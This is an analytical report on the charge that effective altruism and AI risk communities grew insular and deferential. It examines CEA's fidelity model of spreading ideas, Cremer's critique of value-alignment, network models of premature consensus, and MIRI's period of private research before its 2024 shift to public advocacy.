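# The critique that fidelity norms made AI risk communities insular and deferential

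## The fidelity norm and the charge against it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. It starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of moral significance ought to do so. According to The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, inspired by Singer, launched Giving What We Can in 2009 and encouraged its members to pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

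The movement also became an early source of money and people for work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Gleiberman (2023) traces this interest to the movement's first years in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. By 2016 its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had made AI safety a priority, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranked AI at the top of its list of the world's problems. In this report, "AI risk communities" means the overlapping groups whose members worked on existential risk from AI before it drew wide attention: effective altruists, longtermists (who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), rationalists from LessWrong and neighbouring blogs about reasoning, and AI safety researchers.

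From about 2017, EA organisations preferred to spread their ideas through long conversations, conferences and detailed texts, and grew wary of newspapers and social media. The fidelity norm is the expectation that ideas should spread only through channels that preserve their detail and nuance. Critics writing mostly between 2020 and 2023 accused the same communities of elitism, groupthink and deference to a few thinkers, and the habits around the norm are one possible cause. The dispute mixes three questions: whether the communities were insular and deferential, whether control over how ideas spread made them so, and whether their claims about AI were wrong. Answering one does not answer the others, because an insular group can still be right, and it may have become insular for reasons unrelated to how it spread its ideas.

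### The fidelity model

The norm's best-known statement came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the organisation behind the movement's main conferences. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) placed ways of communicating on a continuum from low to high fidelity, according to how much of the original idea survives. He illustrated this with the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out distorted. If each player writes the message down instead, bad handwriting may still distort it a little. If each forwards an email, the last player probably gets an exact copy.

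In Vaughan's account, EA ideas face a slightly different problem. A newspaper reader receives the words well enough, but the ideas are many and depend on one another, so a short article has to drop some of them or their qualifications. The reader then repeats something similar to the original but not the same, such as that EA is about earning as much as possible and giving it to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, or that effective altruists only care about randomised trials.

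Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do a great deal of good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their pay. The full argument depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, what the person is comparatively good at, what skills and standing the job builds, and how readily money can replace other resources. MacAskill had written 15 pages on it in a philosophy journal, and a colleague had written a 100-page master's thesis. In the press it became "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan did not call the press interviews a plain mistake, since the articles had probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the paper, and he granted that trading fidelity for reach is fine in some cases.

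He proposed four tests of a channel. Breadth is how many ideas it has room for, and depth is how much nuance it can carry. Environment is whether people in that setting are willing to change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to get it across more accurately. A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four tests. A long personal conversation and a conference of several days with experts from the community both do well on them.

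The feedback test is narrow, because Vaughan uses "feedback" to mean information about whether a message is arriving intact, not whether it is true. The environment test is similarly one-sided, since it is meant to loosen the audience's opinions, not the speaker's. A listener can still change the speaker's mind, and Vaughan did note that people who meet in person can concentrate on the points where they disagree. But the model measures how accurately people copy an idea, even if the idea is false.

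CEA changed its strategy, turning from mass media, once a key focus, to books and podcasts. It put more weight on bringing people together in person, through EA Global, smaller regional conferences and local groups. It also took more interest in academic credibility, because Vaughan counted academia as a high-fidelity channel. This interest in academia counts somewhat against the charge of insularity, because journals bring in referees whom the movement does not choose.

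### Why publicity could do harm

Vaughan drew on an earlier model of movement growth from Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which placed people on two axes, awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much a person knows about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. Publicity raises awareness across a population, while advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination. Which works better depends on the movement's long-term prospects. If it will reach the same size whatever anyone does, publicity is usually better because it gets the movement there sooner. If it will end in lasting controversy, with nearly everyone aware and only some in favour, its final size depends on inclination, and careless publicity can permanently reduce that size.

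Cotton-Barratt's example has a movement of 10,000 people that grows by ten a day and will level off at a million. An opportunity would bring in 300 people at once, equal to a month's growth, but it is controversial and would put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the movement's current size, that 1% is only 100 people, fewer than the 300 gained, but at full size it is 10,000. By his formula, the gain from reaching full size a month early is the difference between final and current size multiplied by the time saved: 990,000 people for a twelfth of a year, or 82,500 person-years of work. The loss of 10,000 people for twenty years is 200,000 person-years, more than twice the gain.

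The result depends on an invented 1% and on the assumption that a bad impression lasts for decades. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the dollar estimates later in his article were "basically pulled out of my head". He still advised the movement to avoid hostility, keep off controversial topics where listeners might think the speaker represents the movement, generally conform to social norms, and win over good communicators and thought leaders early. In a November 2017 foreword, he wrote that he had left out the extra effort that large movements spend on internal communication and coordination. He thought the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

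The Centre for Effective Altruism found inclination harder to change than awareness, so it concentrated on raising awareness among people who already had relatively high inclination, according to a footnote in its *Models of Community Building*.

Vaughan also worried about dilution. When effective altruists call a cause high-impact, they mean that strong arguments or evidence support it, that the problem is large and neglected, and that people could plausibly solve it. Over time the phrase might come to mean only that a cause has some evidence behind it and a few plausible interventions, and effective altruists would then ask for little that the mainstream does not already accept. Vaughan was uncertain whether this was a serious danger, but thought that low-fidelity channels would make it much worse. He treats drift towards mainstream opinion as a loss, but some of it could be correction,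 and his model provides no way to distinguish the two.

### Objections from people who accepted the model

Members of the movement sometimes openly set the norm aside. In *Introducing Ayuda Efectiva*, Melchor (2020) described the launch of a Spanish effective giving organisation that had hired a PR agency from the start. He acknowledged a "general reticence about mass media" among effective altruists but gave two reasons for going ahead: effective giving is harder to misrepresent than EA as a whole, and a new organisation can often gain more from slightly inaccurate coverage than from none.

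One commenter supported him, and added that "the article on fidelity" had left out risk assessment. The commenter was apparently Vaughan, since the comment treats that article as the commenter's own work. The commenter argued that some misunderstandings do more harm than others, and that effective giving looked like a low-risk idea to spread because it is close to concepts society already has and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular trouble. Another commenter could think of only one bad case, which had arisen in a conversation between two people and not through the media. It isn't always clear which ideas are low-risk, though, since earning to give, which the fidelity model itself uses as a cautionary example, is also an idea about giving.

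A sharper objection came around 2022 from a campaigner with more than six years' experience using social media for social change. The campaigner accepted the model and agreed that conversations, books and podcasts should form the backbone of EA communication, but rejected the conclusion that EA organisations should stay off social media. They argued that silence lowers fidelity, because people on these platforms will discuss the ideas anyway. If no organisation states its own position, newcomers form their inclination towards the ideas from second-hand versions, some from critics and some from well-meaning supporters who have dropped the qualifications. The campaigner also observed that effective altruists habitually answer criticism by citing EA texts, which suits readers who already know the vocabulary but loses the general public.

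The campaigner offered professional experience but no measurements. Still, Vaughan could accept every claim the argument depends on. His tests compare one channel with another, but they don't consider what other people will put into a channel that an organisation abandons. Not everyone inside the movement saw a conflict between fidelity and reach. The forum post *Big tent effective altruism is very important* recommends communication that is both high-fidelity and brief, and warns against coming across as dogmatic, elitist or out of touch.

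### How far the caution reached AI risk

Vaughan wrote about EA ideas in general, and his examples concern charity and careers. The clearest application to AI came almost three years later, in *Memetic downside risks*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) argued there that as ideas spread, they change into versions that are simpler, more striking, more useful or just seem more useful. He began with the example of earning to give. 80,000 Hours had always thought that only a minority of people should earn to give, but found that the public knew the organisation mainly for recommending it. 80,000 Hours believed that this had put off people who would otherwise have taken an interest.

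Aird then imagined an AI researcher who explains why existential risk from artificial general intelligence deserves careful thought. Several newspapers report the remarks. The most widely shared articles announce extinction within twenty years in the headline, show a picture of the Terminator, and omit the researcher's reasonable strategies for reducing the risk. More newspapers copy those articles, and work on AI safety ends up less respected than before. Aird recommended the fidelity model as one source of guidance. He also called many of his claims somewhat speculative, asked for empirical evidence, and allowed that some people might already be too cautious.

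Cotton-Barratt had discussed existential risk separately in 2015, and his advice there had less to do with the media. Global poverty work already had proven interventions, but existential risk work did not, and he thought a shortage of credible work was holding back attention to the subject. He therefore favoured research that visibly helped with the problem, even over research with a bigger short-term effect. He added that avoiding opponents could matter especially for causes that would have to succeed through policy.

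The comment on Melchor's post implies something similar, although it does not mention AI. If ideas close to common sense need little caution, then the idea that machines could cause human extinction presumably needs a lot.

These documents offer advice and express a shared worry, but none records an AI safety organisation adopting the four tests as a rule, and practice was looser than the theory. MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came with a media push in 2022. The push led a forum user, JamesOz, to discuss "media lock-in" in *JamesOz's Shortform*. This happens when journalists find an unflattering label for a movement and repeat it until it sticks, as they did with "white and middle-class" for the climate group Extinction Rebellion. JamesOz guessed that the label for EA would have something to do with elitism.

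### What the critics attacked

Few of the critics of 2020 to 2023 criticised the fidelity model by name. Carla Zoe Cremer's 2020 essay attacked value-alignment, which in EA means sharing the movement's goals and, critics say, its worldview. (The term does not refer here to the alignment of AI systems.) Others objected to the concentration of funding or to secrecy, including organisations' decisions not to publish research they considered an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

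Gleiberman came closer than most to addressing the question of channels. She collected over 12,000 online documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them. She objects to CEA's control over how outsiders see EA, and cites a long list of guides on how to talk to different audiences, along with CEA's advice that members consult it before giving interviews. But her argument is based on CEA's funnel model, in which newcomers arrive through global poverty and some move on towards existential risk. She reads the simple public picture of EA as a deliberate strategy, whereas Vaughan saw distortion by the press. Her documents are good evidence that the guides and the stages existed, but weaker evidence of motive. One member she quotes took several years to come round to longtermism and "never felt duped". She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than they were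 on their own forums.

The critique of fidelity norms is partly pieced together from separate sources. Its premises about how ideas should spread come from CEA's own documents, while most of its accusations come from people who were writing about something else. Whether the norms caused the alleged insularity and deference is an empirical question.

### The charge as a chain

Insularity means getting information, collaborators and criticism mostly from one's own group. Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, not because of the reasons they give. Groupthink is agreement that social pressure or shared background sustains when the evidence alone would not. These can occur separately, since a patient can defer to a trusted doctor without any groupthink, and members of an insular group can still disagree with each other.

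With the gaps filled in, the charge runs through five links.

1. Controlled channels select similar people. The evidence would be a comparison of background and prior beliefs, either between people who arrived through conversations and conferences and people who arrived through the press, or between newcomers before and after 2017. CEA's stated focus on the already inclined shows an intention to select by attitude. It does not show the result, and a movement that began among Oxford philosophers might have drawn much the same people without any model.

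2. Similar people rely on few sources. Here one needs to know what members read, whom they cite and how far they move towards a respected person's opinion. Agreement proves little, since people can reach the same conclusion separately. The useful measure is the gap between what someone professes and their independent view, which is what they would believe from the arguments alone. Deference does its damage when observers count heads. If a hundred people have all deferred to the same three, their agreement adds almost nothing to what the three already believed.

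3. Reliance on few sources makes criticism costly. This does not follow automatically, because a thinker whom everybody reads has no power to punish anybody merely by being read. The same small circle would also have to influence grants, jobs, invitations or reputations. Testimony from critics counts for something. A record of what happened to them afterwards, set beside similar people who kept quiet, would count for more.

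4. Costly criticism becomes rare. A tally of critical posts will not settle this, since a forum can be full of quarrels over details while nobody touches the premises. Evidence for this link has to separate those two kinds of criticism. It also has to catch the objections that people thought of and withheld, which probably means surveys or anonymous writing.

5. Errors then persist. This needs a particular belief that the community held, that was wrong, that somebody outside had already challenged on good grounds, and that lasted longer than it would have in a more open field. It is the hardest link to establish, and the only one that bears directly on whether the claims about AI were false.

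A reader who gives each of the five links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Some of the individual accusations could be true even if the whole chain is not. For example, members might defer heavily because the subject is difficult and few people had studied it, rather than because of any media policy.

Defenders of the norm can use Vaughan's own tests to predict the opposite, that channels with depth and feedback should produce more scrutiny than mass media would, and from better-informed people. A detailed text sets out its premises, so a sceptic can say which one is false, whereas a headline about killer robots offers nothing to check. In a long conversation, the sceptic can also put the objection to the person who made the argument and get an answer.

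Both predictions could hold, for different objections. Patient readers will often find a bad step in a detailed argument, but people selected for sharing a bad starting assumption are apt to pass over it however long they talk. One could judge between the two sides by checking where the objections that changed minds came from. It would favour the critics if outsiders who finally read the detailed arguments raised serious points that no insider had considered, and the defenders if those outsiders mostly repeated what insiders had already debated.

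## Cremer's 2020 argument against value-alignment

In July 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer posted *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Her argument covers most of the chain above, from the gathering of similar people to mistakes that nobody corrects, though she wrote almost nothing about newspapers or social media. She drew mostly on her own experience of the movement between 2015 and 2020. She described tendencies and admitted she did not know how often they occurred.

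### Why members prefer the like-minded

Cremer starts from the movement's aim of doing as much good as possible with every dollar and hour. People with this aim will prefer colleagues who agree with them because agreement saves time, and this preference can develop without bad intentions. She grants that it makes some sense, since a team that had to keep debating the value of the scientific method wouldn't get much done.

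Cremer argued that people who agree rarely examine what they agree about. She called an assumption explicit if a group has examined it and consciously adopted it, such as the premise that resources should go where they do the most good. An implicit assumption is one that people know to be one of several options but believe without examining it properly. A mute assumption is one they don't notice they hold. She suggested that effective altruists' unexamined assumptions might include the value of technological progress, a preference for technical fixes, the supreme usefulness of intelligence and the idea that change comes through elites. She left the case for each to another post.

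Organisations often used the term "value-alignment", but it had no agreed definition. Cremer found that in their documents it could mean supporting and spreading EA, sharing a worldview, working on the most important problems or doing whatever has the highest value. She took it to mean that someone had adopted enough of the movement's values, methods, diet, donation habits and priorities to pass an unstated threshold. Because critical thinking is one of those values, disagreement on marginal points is welcome, but disagreement on central ones can mark someone as misaligned. The 2023 critique *Doing EA Better*, excerpted in *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, went further and equated value-alignment with orthodoxy.

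Selection of this kind is not always suspicious. In a later forum discussion, one member defended selecting for scope sensitivity, which means caring about a problem in proportion to its size. The member argued that appointing people without it to the board of an EA organisation would be like Extinction Rebellion appointing people who are less concerned about climate change. But they thought that people who talk about value-alignment are often looking for something else, such as whether a candidate identifies as an effective altruist or who the candidate's friends are. People who share scope sensitivity can still disagree about AI, and are more likely to than people picked from one circle of friends.

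Cremer's quotations about dilution connect her argument to the fidelity norm. A CEA document that she quotes extends Vaughan's worry about diluted ideas to people, warning that "a less aligned group of individuals, could come to dominate the community". If less aligned people can dilute the message, selecting for alignment is a way to protect it. The document thus provides a motive for the first link in the chain, in CEA's own words, but again no evidence of the result. Another of Cremer's quotations, which warns against "flooding" the movement with people who are not value-aligned, is weaker evidence, because a commenter pointed out that its author had since withdrawn from the community and was a poor guide to what EA believes.

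### How the preference feeds on itself

Cremer named three features of the movement that strengthen the preference over time: homogeneity, hierarchy and an unusual esteem for intelligence.

Cremer cited surveys in which members were mostly young, white, male, non-religious and highly educated, much like the founders. She treated this homogeneity as a likely sign that members thought alike, not as proof.

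Hierarchy came from a handful of central organisations that made grants, set research agendas and advised people where to donate. Staff moved between them, sometimes from an organisation that received money to one that gave it. Their representatives also met each year at an invitation-only leaders' forum. A CEA staff member replied that the forum was for sharing updates and getting advice, that as far as CEA knew nobody used it to make movement-wide decisions, and that participants arrived and left with differing views. Cremer doubted that organisations would attend if the forum had no influence on their later decisions, and the staff member agreed that it surely had some, much as any conference does.

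Her argument depends most on the third feature. She thought that reputation in EA depended on perceived intelligence, and that members found a few people intimidatingly clever and considered it humble to move their own views towards those people's. The people she named included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nick Bostrom and MacAskill, all well known for work on AI risk or longtermism. By her account, members trusted these leaders most, other effective altruists next and the average academic expert least.

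This ordering weakens criticism from both insiders and outsiders. An insider puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether she disagrees with it or doesn't understand it, and she risks looking slow if she speaks up. An outsider's objection gets properly investigated only if an insider, preferably an influential one, finds it plausible enough to spend resources on. The more alike the insiders are, the less likely that becomes. Leaders keep hiring and funding people who resemble them, and people who feel out of place leave or never join. Members who rely on EA blogs, forum posts and long podcasts also have less contact with other worldviews. CEA's fidelity strategy favoured long podcasts, among other formats.

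The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Cremer reported that other members shared her worries and had kept quiet because they feared losing respect or funding. This is direct testimony that criticism is risky, although it is second-hand and gives no numbers. Her evidence of reverence is weaker. She quoted fans' questions to MacAskill, which one reader thought were just nice things to say at a public question session, and some mock-heroic "facts" about Yudkowsky that were more than eleven years old and, according to another commenter, "definitely jest". She also wrote that all the revered people she knew of were men, and readers responded by naming women they admired at least as much, including the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the journalist Kelsey Piper.

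### What the survey figures show

The only figures Cremer gives on how members think are about ethics. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Deontology holds that some duties bind regardless of consequences, and virtue ethics starts from good character. In the 2019 EA survey, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. The table gives all the percentages she reported, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

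| Respondents | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Remainder | Consequentialists among those choosing one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA, 2014 | 69% | 2% | 5% | 24% | 91% |
| EA, 2015 | 69% | 3% | 5% | 23% | 90% |
| EA, 2017 | 64% | 4% | 5% | 27% | 88% |
| EA, 2019 | 81% | 3% | 7% | 9% | 89% |
| Philosophers | 23% | 25% | 18% | 34% | 35% |

Effective altruists are far more consequentialist than philosophers by any reasonable count. Their consequentialist share apparently rose from 64% in 2017 to 81% in 2019, but the shares for deontology and virtue ethics barely changed. Nearly all of the increase therefore matches a fall in the share who picked none of the three theories, which could reflect a change in the wording of the question or in who answered it. Among those who did pick one, the consequentialist share stayed at around 90%. These figures support Cremer's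 claim that the movement was ethically homogeneous, but not the claim that it was becoming more so.

Cremer offered two possible explanations for why most effective altruists are consequentialists: either consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at seeing it, or something else made them converge, such as pre-selection, shared reading or groupthink. Pre-selection seems the most natural of these. A movement that asks people to do as much good as they can will attract people who already judge acts by the good they do, and one commenter thought a strong consequentialist leaning was to be expected. To tell selection from later persuasion, someone would have to ask newcomers about their ethics when they arrive and again a few years later. The fidelity norm cannot have created the consequentialist majority, which already existed in 2014, before CEA changed its strategy.

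Ethical theory is also a narrow measure, since two consequentialists can disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and a deontologist can share Yudkowsky's fears. Cremer acknowledged that there was little data on cognitive diversity, the variety in how people think. She wrote that this data and her own experience were "simply insufficient" to settle the matter, and she asked for more research.

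### What other members replied

The essay drew 49 comments, many of them friendly, and CEA awarded it fifth place and $200 in that month's Forum Prize. This reception seems to count against her theory that the community discourages deep criticism. Cremer could answer that she did not challenge the movement's basic premise, and that her theory predicts a welcome for criticism that leaves that premise intact. If so, the prize is not evidence either way, and only the treatment of more fundamental critics could test the theory. Her later paper with Luke Kemp, which met a rougher reception, comes closer to such a test.

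One commenter, who had worked in machine learning and philosophy, pointed out that pioneers in those fields are also treated with awe and inspire plenty of memes. The commenter agreed that EA was too insular and paid too much attention to intelligence compared with achievement, but thought that having highly respected individuals was not unusual. Cremer accepted the comparison, but replied that she had called the tendencies "maladaptive" given the movement's goal, not abnormal. A group that hopes to work out what is good and then act on behalf of humanity needs much better ways of finding its mistakes than a football club with a fan culture does.

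Her answer depends on how ambitious the movement is, which another commenter disputed. On this view, longtermists are an interest group that speaks up for the future. They won't decide the future by themselves, and their main project, reducing existential risk, is good according to almost every ethical theory people hold. If they were going to determine humanity's whole future, they ought to be far more diverse, but an interest group can put efficiency ahead of diversity.

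This reply is a good one about values, but it doesn't address beliefs about facts. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction would be bad and still disagree about whether AI is likely to cause it, how soon, and which research would help. A homogeneous group could get these questions wrong without noticing. The same commenter accepted several of Cremer's specific complaints, including that members defer to leaders without checking whether the leaders deserve it.

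Another commenter thought that people doing the direct work were more sceptical and considered more alternatives, while those less involved deferred more. If so, the experts' agreement is better evidence than Cremer feared, but the case for the fidelity norm is weaker. Long texts and conversations are supposed to convey ideas with their qualifications, yet this member conceded that newcomers hear more certainty than the inner circle has. The commenter blamed the lack of any formal system for spreading ideas, which gave a few reputable people and some old but popular writings outsized influence.

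Another commenter in the thread could not think of any belief they held just because a high-status effective altruist held it. Peter Singer had changed their mind, but with arguments. A useful reply pointed out that a person who hears arguments mostly from one community will drift towards its views even if she checks every argument herself, because she rarely encounters competing premises. Insularity can therefore do harm even without deference, and encouraging members to think for themselves would not solve the problem.

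The thread also included a modest proposal that when members cite a respected person's belief, they give that person's reason for it, so that listeners have something to argue with.

### A model of premature agreement

Philosophers of science have formally modeled a worry much like Cremer's. In the comments, she pointed to the models in Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall's book *The Misinformation Age* and guessed that a community without central stars would reach agreement more slowly. The best-known result of this kind comes from Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

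In a medical example, ten doctors have an old treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds either 51% or 49% of the time, and they don't know which. In each round, every doctor gives ten patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, and updates her beliefs. A success with the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 51/49, or about 1.04, and a failure divides them by the same number. A doctor who gives up on the new treatment also stops producing evidence about it, so if all ten give up on it when it is actually better, they never discover their mistake.

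Suppose the new treatment is better, and every doctor starts 55% confident of this. A doctor will abandon it once she has seen six more failures than successes. If all ten doctors share their results, they judge by the same hundred patients, and there is about a 24% chance that no more than 47 of these recover. In that case, the whole group permanently abandons the better treatment after one round. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. Each has about a 15% chance of abandoning the treatment, but the chance that all ten do so together is below 2%, because they aren't all judging by the same patients. Those who keep using it can still persuade the others to return to it.

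Zollman simulated many rounds with varied starting beliefs and found the same trade-off. Fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often than sparsely connected ones. He showed in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that stubbornness can have a similar benefit, because people with strong initial opinions keep testing longer. But stubborn people who also barely communicate may take far too long to agree.

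Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor examined whether this holds in a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that dense connections did harm only where learning was hard, with few investigators, few observations per round and a very small difference between the options. In other settings, more communication was harmless or helpful. In the medical example, if the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, the fully connected group's chance of giving up in the first round falls from 24% to under 2%.

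Early work on AI risk probably did fall within that narrow range, since few people worked on it and the evidence was sparse and ambiguous. But the doctors in the model share raw results and never defer to one another, so the model doesn't cover members who pass on a leader's conclusion without the reasons, which may be worse. The result also partly supports defenders of insularity. A small group that is partly cut off from its wider field may keep investigating an idea that the field dropped too early, and advocates of AI safety could describe their own history that way. The danger in the model is dense connection among everybody who is still investigating. Conferences and long conversations among people who already know the ideas create such connections.

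### How many values the movement can admit

A movement may need some agreement to exist at all. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, argued that EA could not admit a much wider range of values than it already did. She distinguished a "little tent", in which a gift counts as effective if it promotes the impartial good (everyone's good counted without favouritism), from a "big tent", in which it need only promote whatever the giver values.

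She tested the idea of a big tent with invented donors. Anne supports reproductive care for very poor women abroad. Beatriz supports reproductive rights in the United States. Chuck supports his sister's organisation, which improves care that is already adequate in their wealthy town. Each pursues a sincere value efficiently, so a big-tent EA would have to approve of all three, and it would amount to the commonplace advice to choose the more effective of two charities with exactly the same aim.

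Berg thinks members would lose a common standard for criticising one another's choices. She cites Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who warned that if EA accepted any plan that wasn't really ineffective, members would stop feeling pressure from their peers to change their approach. Wiblin expects this pressure to correct mistakes, while Cremer expects it to produce conformity. It could do either, depending on whether peers demand a good justification or a familiar conclusion.

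Cases like Beatriz's have happened among real members. In *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice*, Worley recalled asking the forum about effective giving for abortion rights in America. The question proved controversial, while one with the same structure about something closer to most members' values did not. Worley wanted the movement to help people do good effectively without deciding for them what is good. A commenter on the post replied that EA should keep to aims almost nobody disputes, such as preventing extinction.

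A compromise would let members disagree about what the impartial good includes, such as whether it includes animals. Berg doubted that this would work. Her example is a donor who believes that we have obligations only to humans and pays for factory-farmed meat in a famine. He promotes the impartial good as he understands it, but other members would think he was causing serious harm. Berg also considered a movement that welcomes donors of every kind and then steers them towards its real priorities. She expected this to backfire because people dislike feeling manipulated. Gleiberman later accused the movement of steering donors in a similar way.

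The little tent still has room for some people who reject consequentialism, such as a deontologist like W. D. Ross, who recognised a duty to do as much good as possible alongside other duties. But a movement built on Berg's standard would lean heavily towards consequentialism even without groupthink, which makes the 81% less surprising.

That standard does not require members to admire the same thinkers, read the same blogs or expect the same things of AI, and Cremer did not ask the movement to give up its premise. The standard and her critique are therefore compatible in principle, but in practice it is difficult to hire and fund people for their commitment to the premise without also selecting for everything that usually comes with it. A long-standing associate of 80,000 Hours later said they had been "moderately on the receiving end" of the concept of value-alignment, partly because they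 had taken several years to come round to utilitarianism, longtermism and AI safety.

There is little evidence on whether this selection leads organisations to make worse decisions. In the discussion of *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, one writer describes an informal attempt to check. They wanted Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, to hire more outside experts, so they made a spreadsheet of every major problem they knew of that it had faced and noted whether people from outside the movement had helped. To the writer's dismay, the outsiders had done better in some cases and worse in about as many others.

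## Trust in MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the admired figures Cremer named, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. By 2018 it was the largest group working only on existential risk from AI, according to *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*. It studied alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and favoured mathematical work that academics were unlikely to produce. Anyone deciding how much to worry about AI had some reason to care what MIRI's researchers thought, but from late 2018 they kept most of their new results private.

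### Research that outsiders could not read

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares also invited software engineers to apply, so some readers had to consider joining a programme whose technical details they could not yet see.

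He described MIRI's purpose as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He had been muddled about infinity at ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought researchers were still muddled about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

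Much of Soares's case for privacy was about saving time. He put MIRI's work at the same stage as Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism, or earlier. Faraday recorded his intuitions in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and other scientists could do little with them until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Soares thought writing up MIRI's work would take a lot of effort and help almost nobody, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood them. Vaughan also worried about misunderstanding, but he recommended detailed texts and long conversations as the remedy, while Soares preferred not to push the ideas on anyone until they were clearer.

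Soares also feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to keep errors within known limits, carries no such danger because it does not speed up ordinary computation. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought this called for caution and possibly very long delays.

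According to Soares, this fear had made researchers shy away from whole lines of thought. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea first and judge its safety before releasing it more widely. He admitted that some of the fears had looked "paranoid or silly" on reflection, but still thought it useful to postpone the safety check.

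These are reasonable grounds for withholding work. Few scientists publish their rough notes, and someone who thinks an idea is dangerous shouldn't publish it just to reassure readers. But these grounds don't give outsiders a reason to believe the conclusions of the withheld work. Soares claimed that one benefit of withholding it was freedom from pressure to justify MIRI's intuitions to wide audiences. That pressure may expose mistaken intuitions, although it wastes time if the intuitions are sound.

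Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial costs. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and work with outside researchers on the same problems, and it would get less scientific feedback from visitors and remote scholars. Rob Bensinger linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), where one reader thought the policy was very bad for outreach and field-building but sensible for an organisation that wanted only to make research progress.

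Outsiders could still see the broad themes. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. It wanted systems whose workings people could understand from the start, and it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. It also continued to publish some work. In 2020 this included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. A paper by Kosoy and Appel appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. But MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a mathematician who checked every published proof would have learned little about the rest.

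Some people trusted results they had not seen. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI system can justify trusting a successor that it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Without a proof to read, one commenter definitely trusted that Soares was telling the truth, and counted the result as progress of the kind MIRI had made before the policy. The commenter acknowledged that the result might have turned out less useful than hoped. There was little reason to doubt Soares's honesty, but it could not establish whether the solution was correct or whether it mattered.

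Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon, and that some of his colleagues hoped it would lead to a way to tackle the entire list of basic alignment problems. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included his judgment that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and outsiders without the technical details could not help him decide.

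MIRI reported the failure plainly, and research this speculative often fails even when done openly. Soares had expected the policy to bring a "significant net speed-up", and two years later he cited slow progress as part of the reason for losing hope, but nobody knows how fast the work would have gone without secrecy. The case is better evidence about trust than about secrecy. People who relied on MIRI's excitement in 2018 were trusting a judgement that its leaders later reversed, and they had no way to anticipate the reversal.

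Donors were in much the same position. Soares had predicted that they would find it harder to tell whether MIRI's work deserved support. MIRI nevertheless listed about $6.4 million in contributions for 2020 and decided it did not need a formal fundraiser that winter. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of this, more than two-thirds. A large funder can ask questions in private, but everyone else sees only that it made the grant, and so has another conclusion to take on trust.

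### The turn to public argument

MIRI later changed its strategy almost completely. Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, wrote as its new chief executive that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change its "new top priority". Gretta Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

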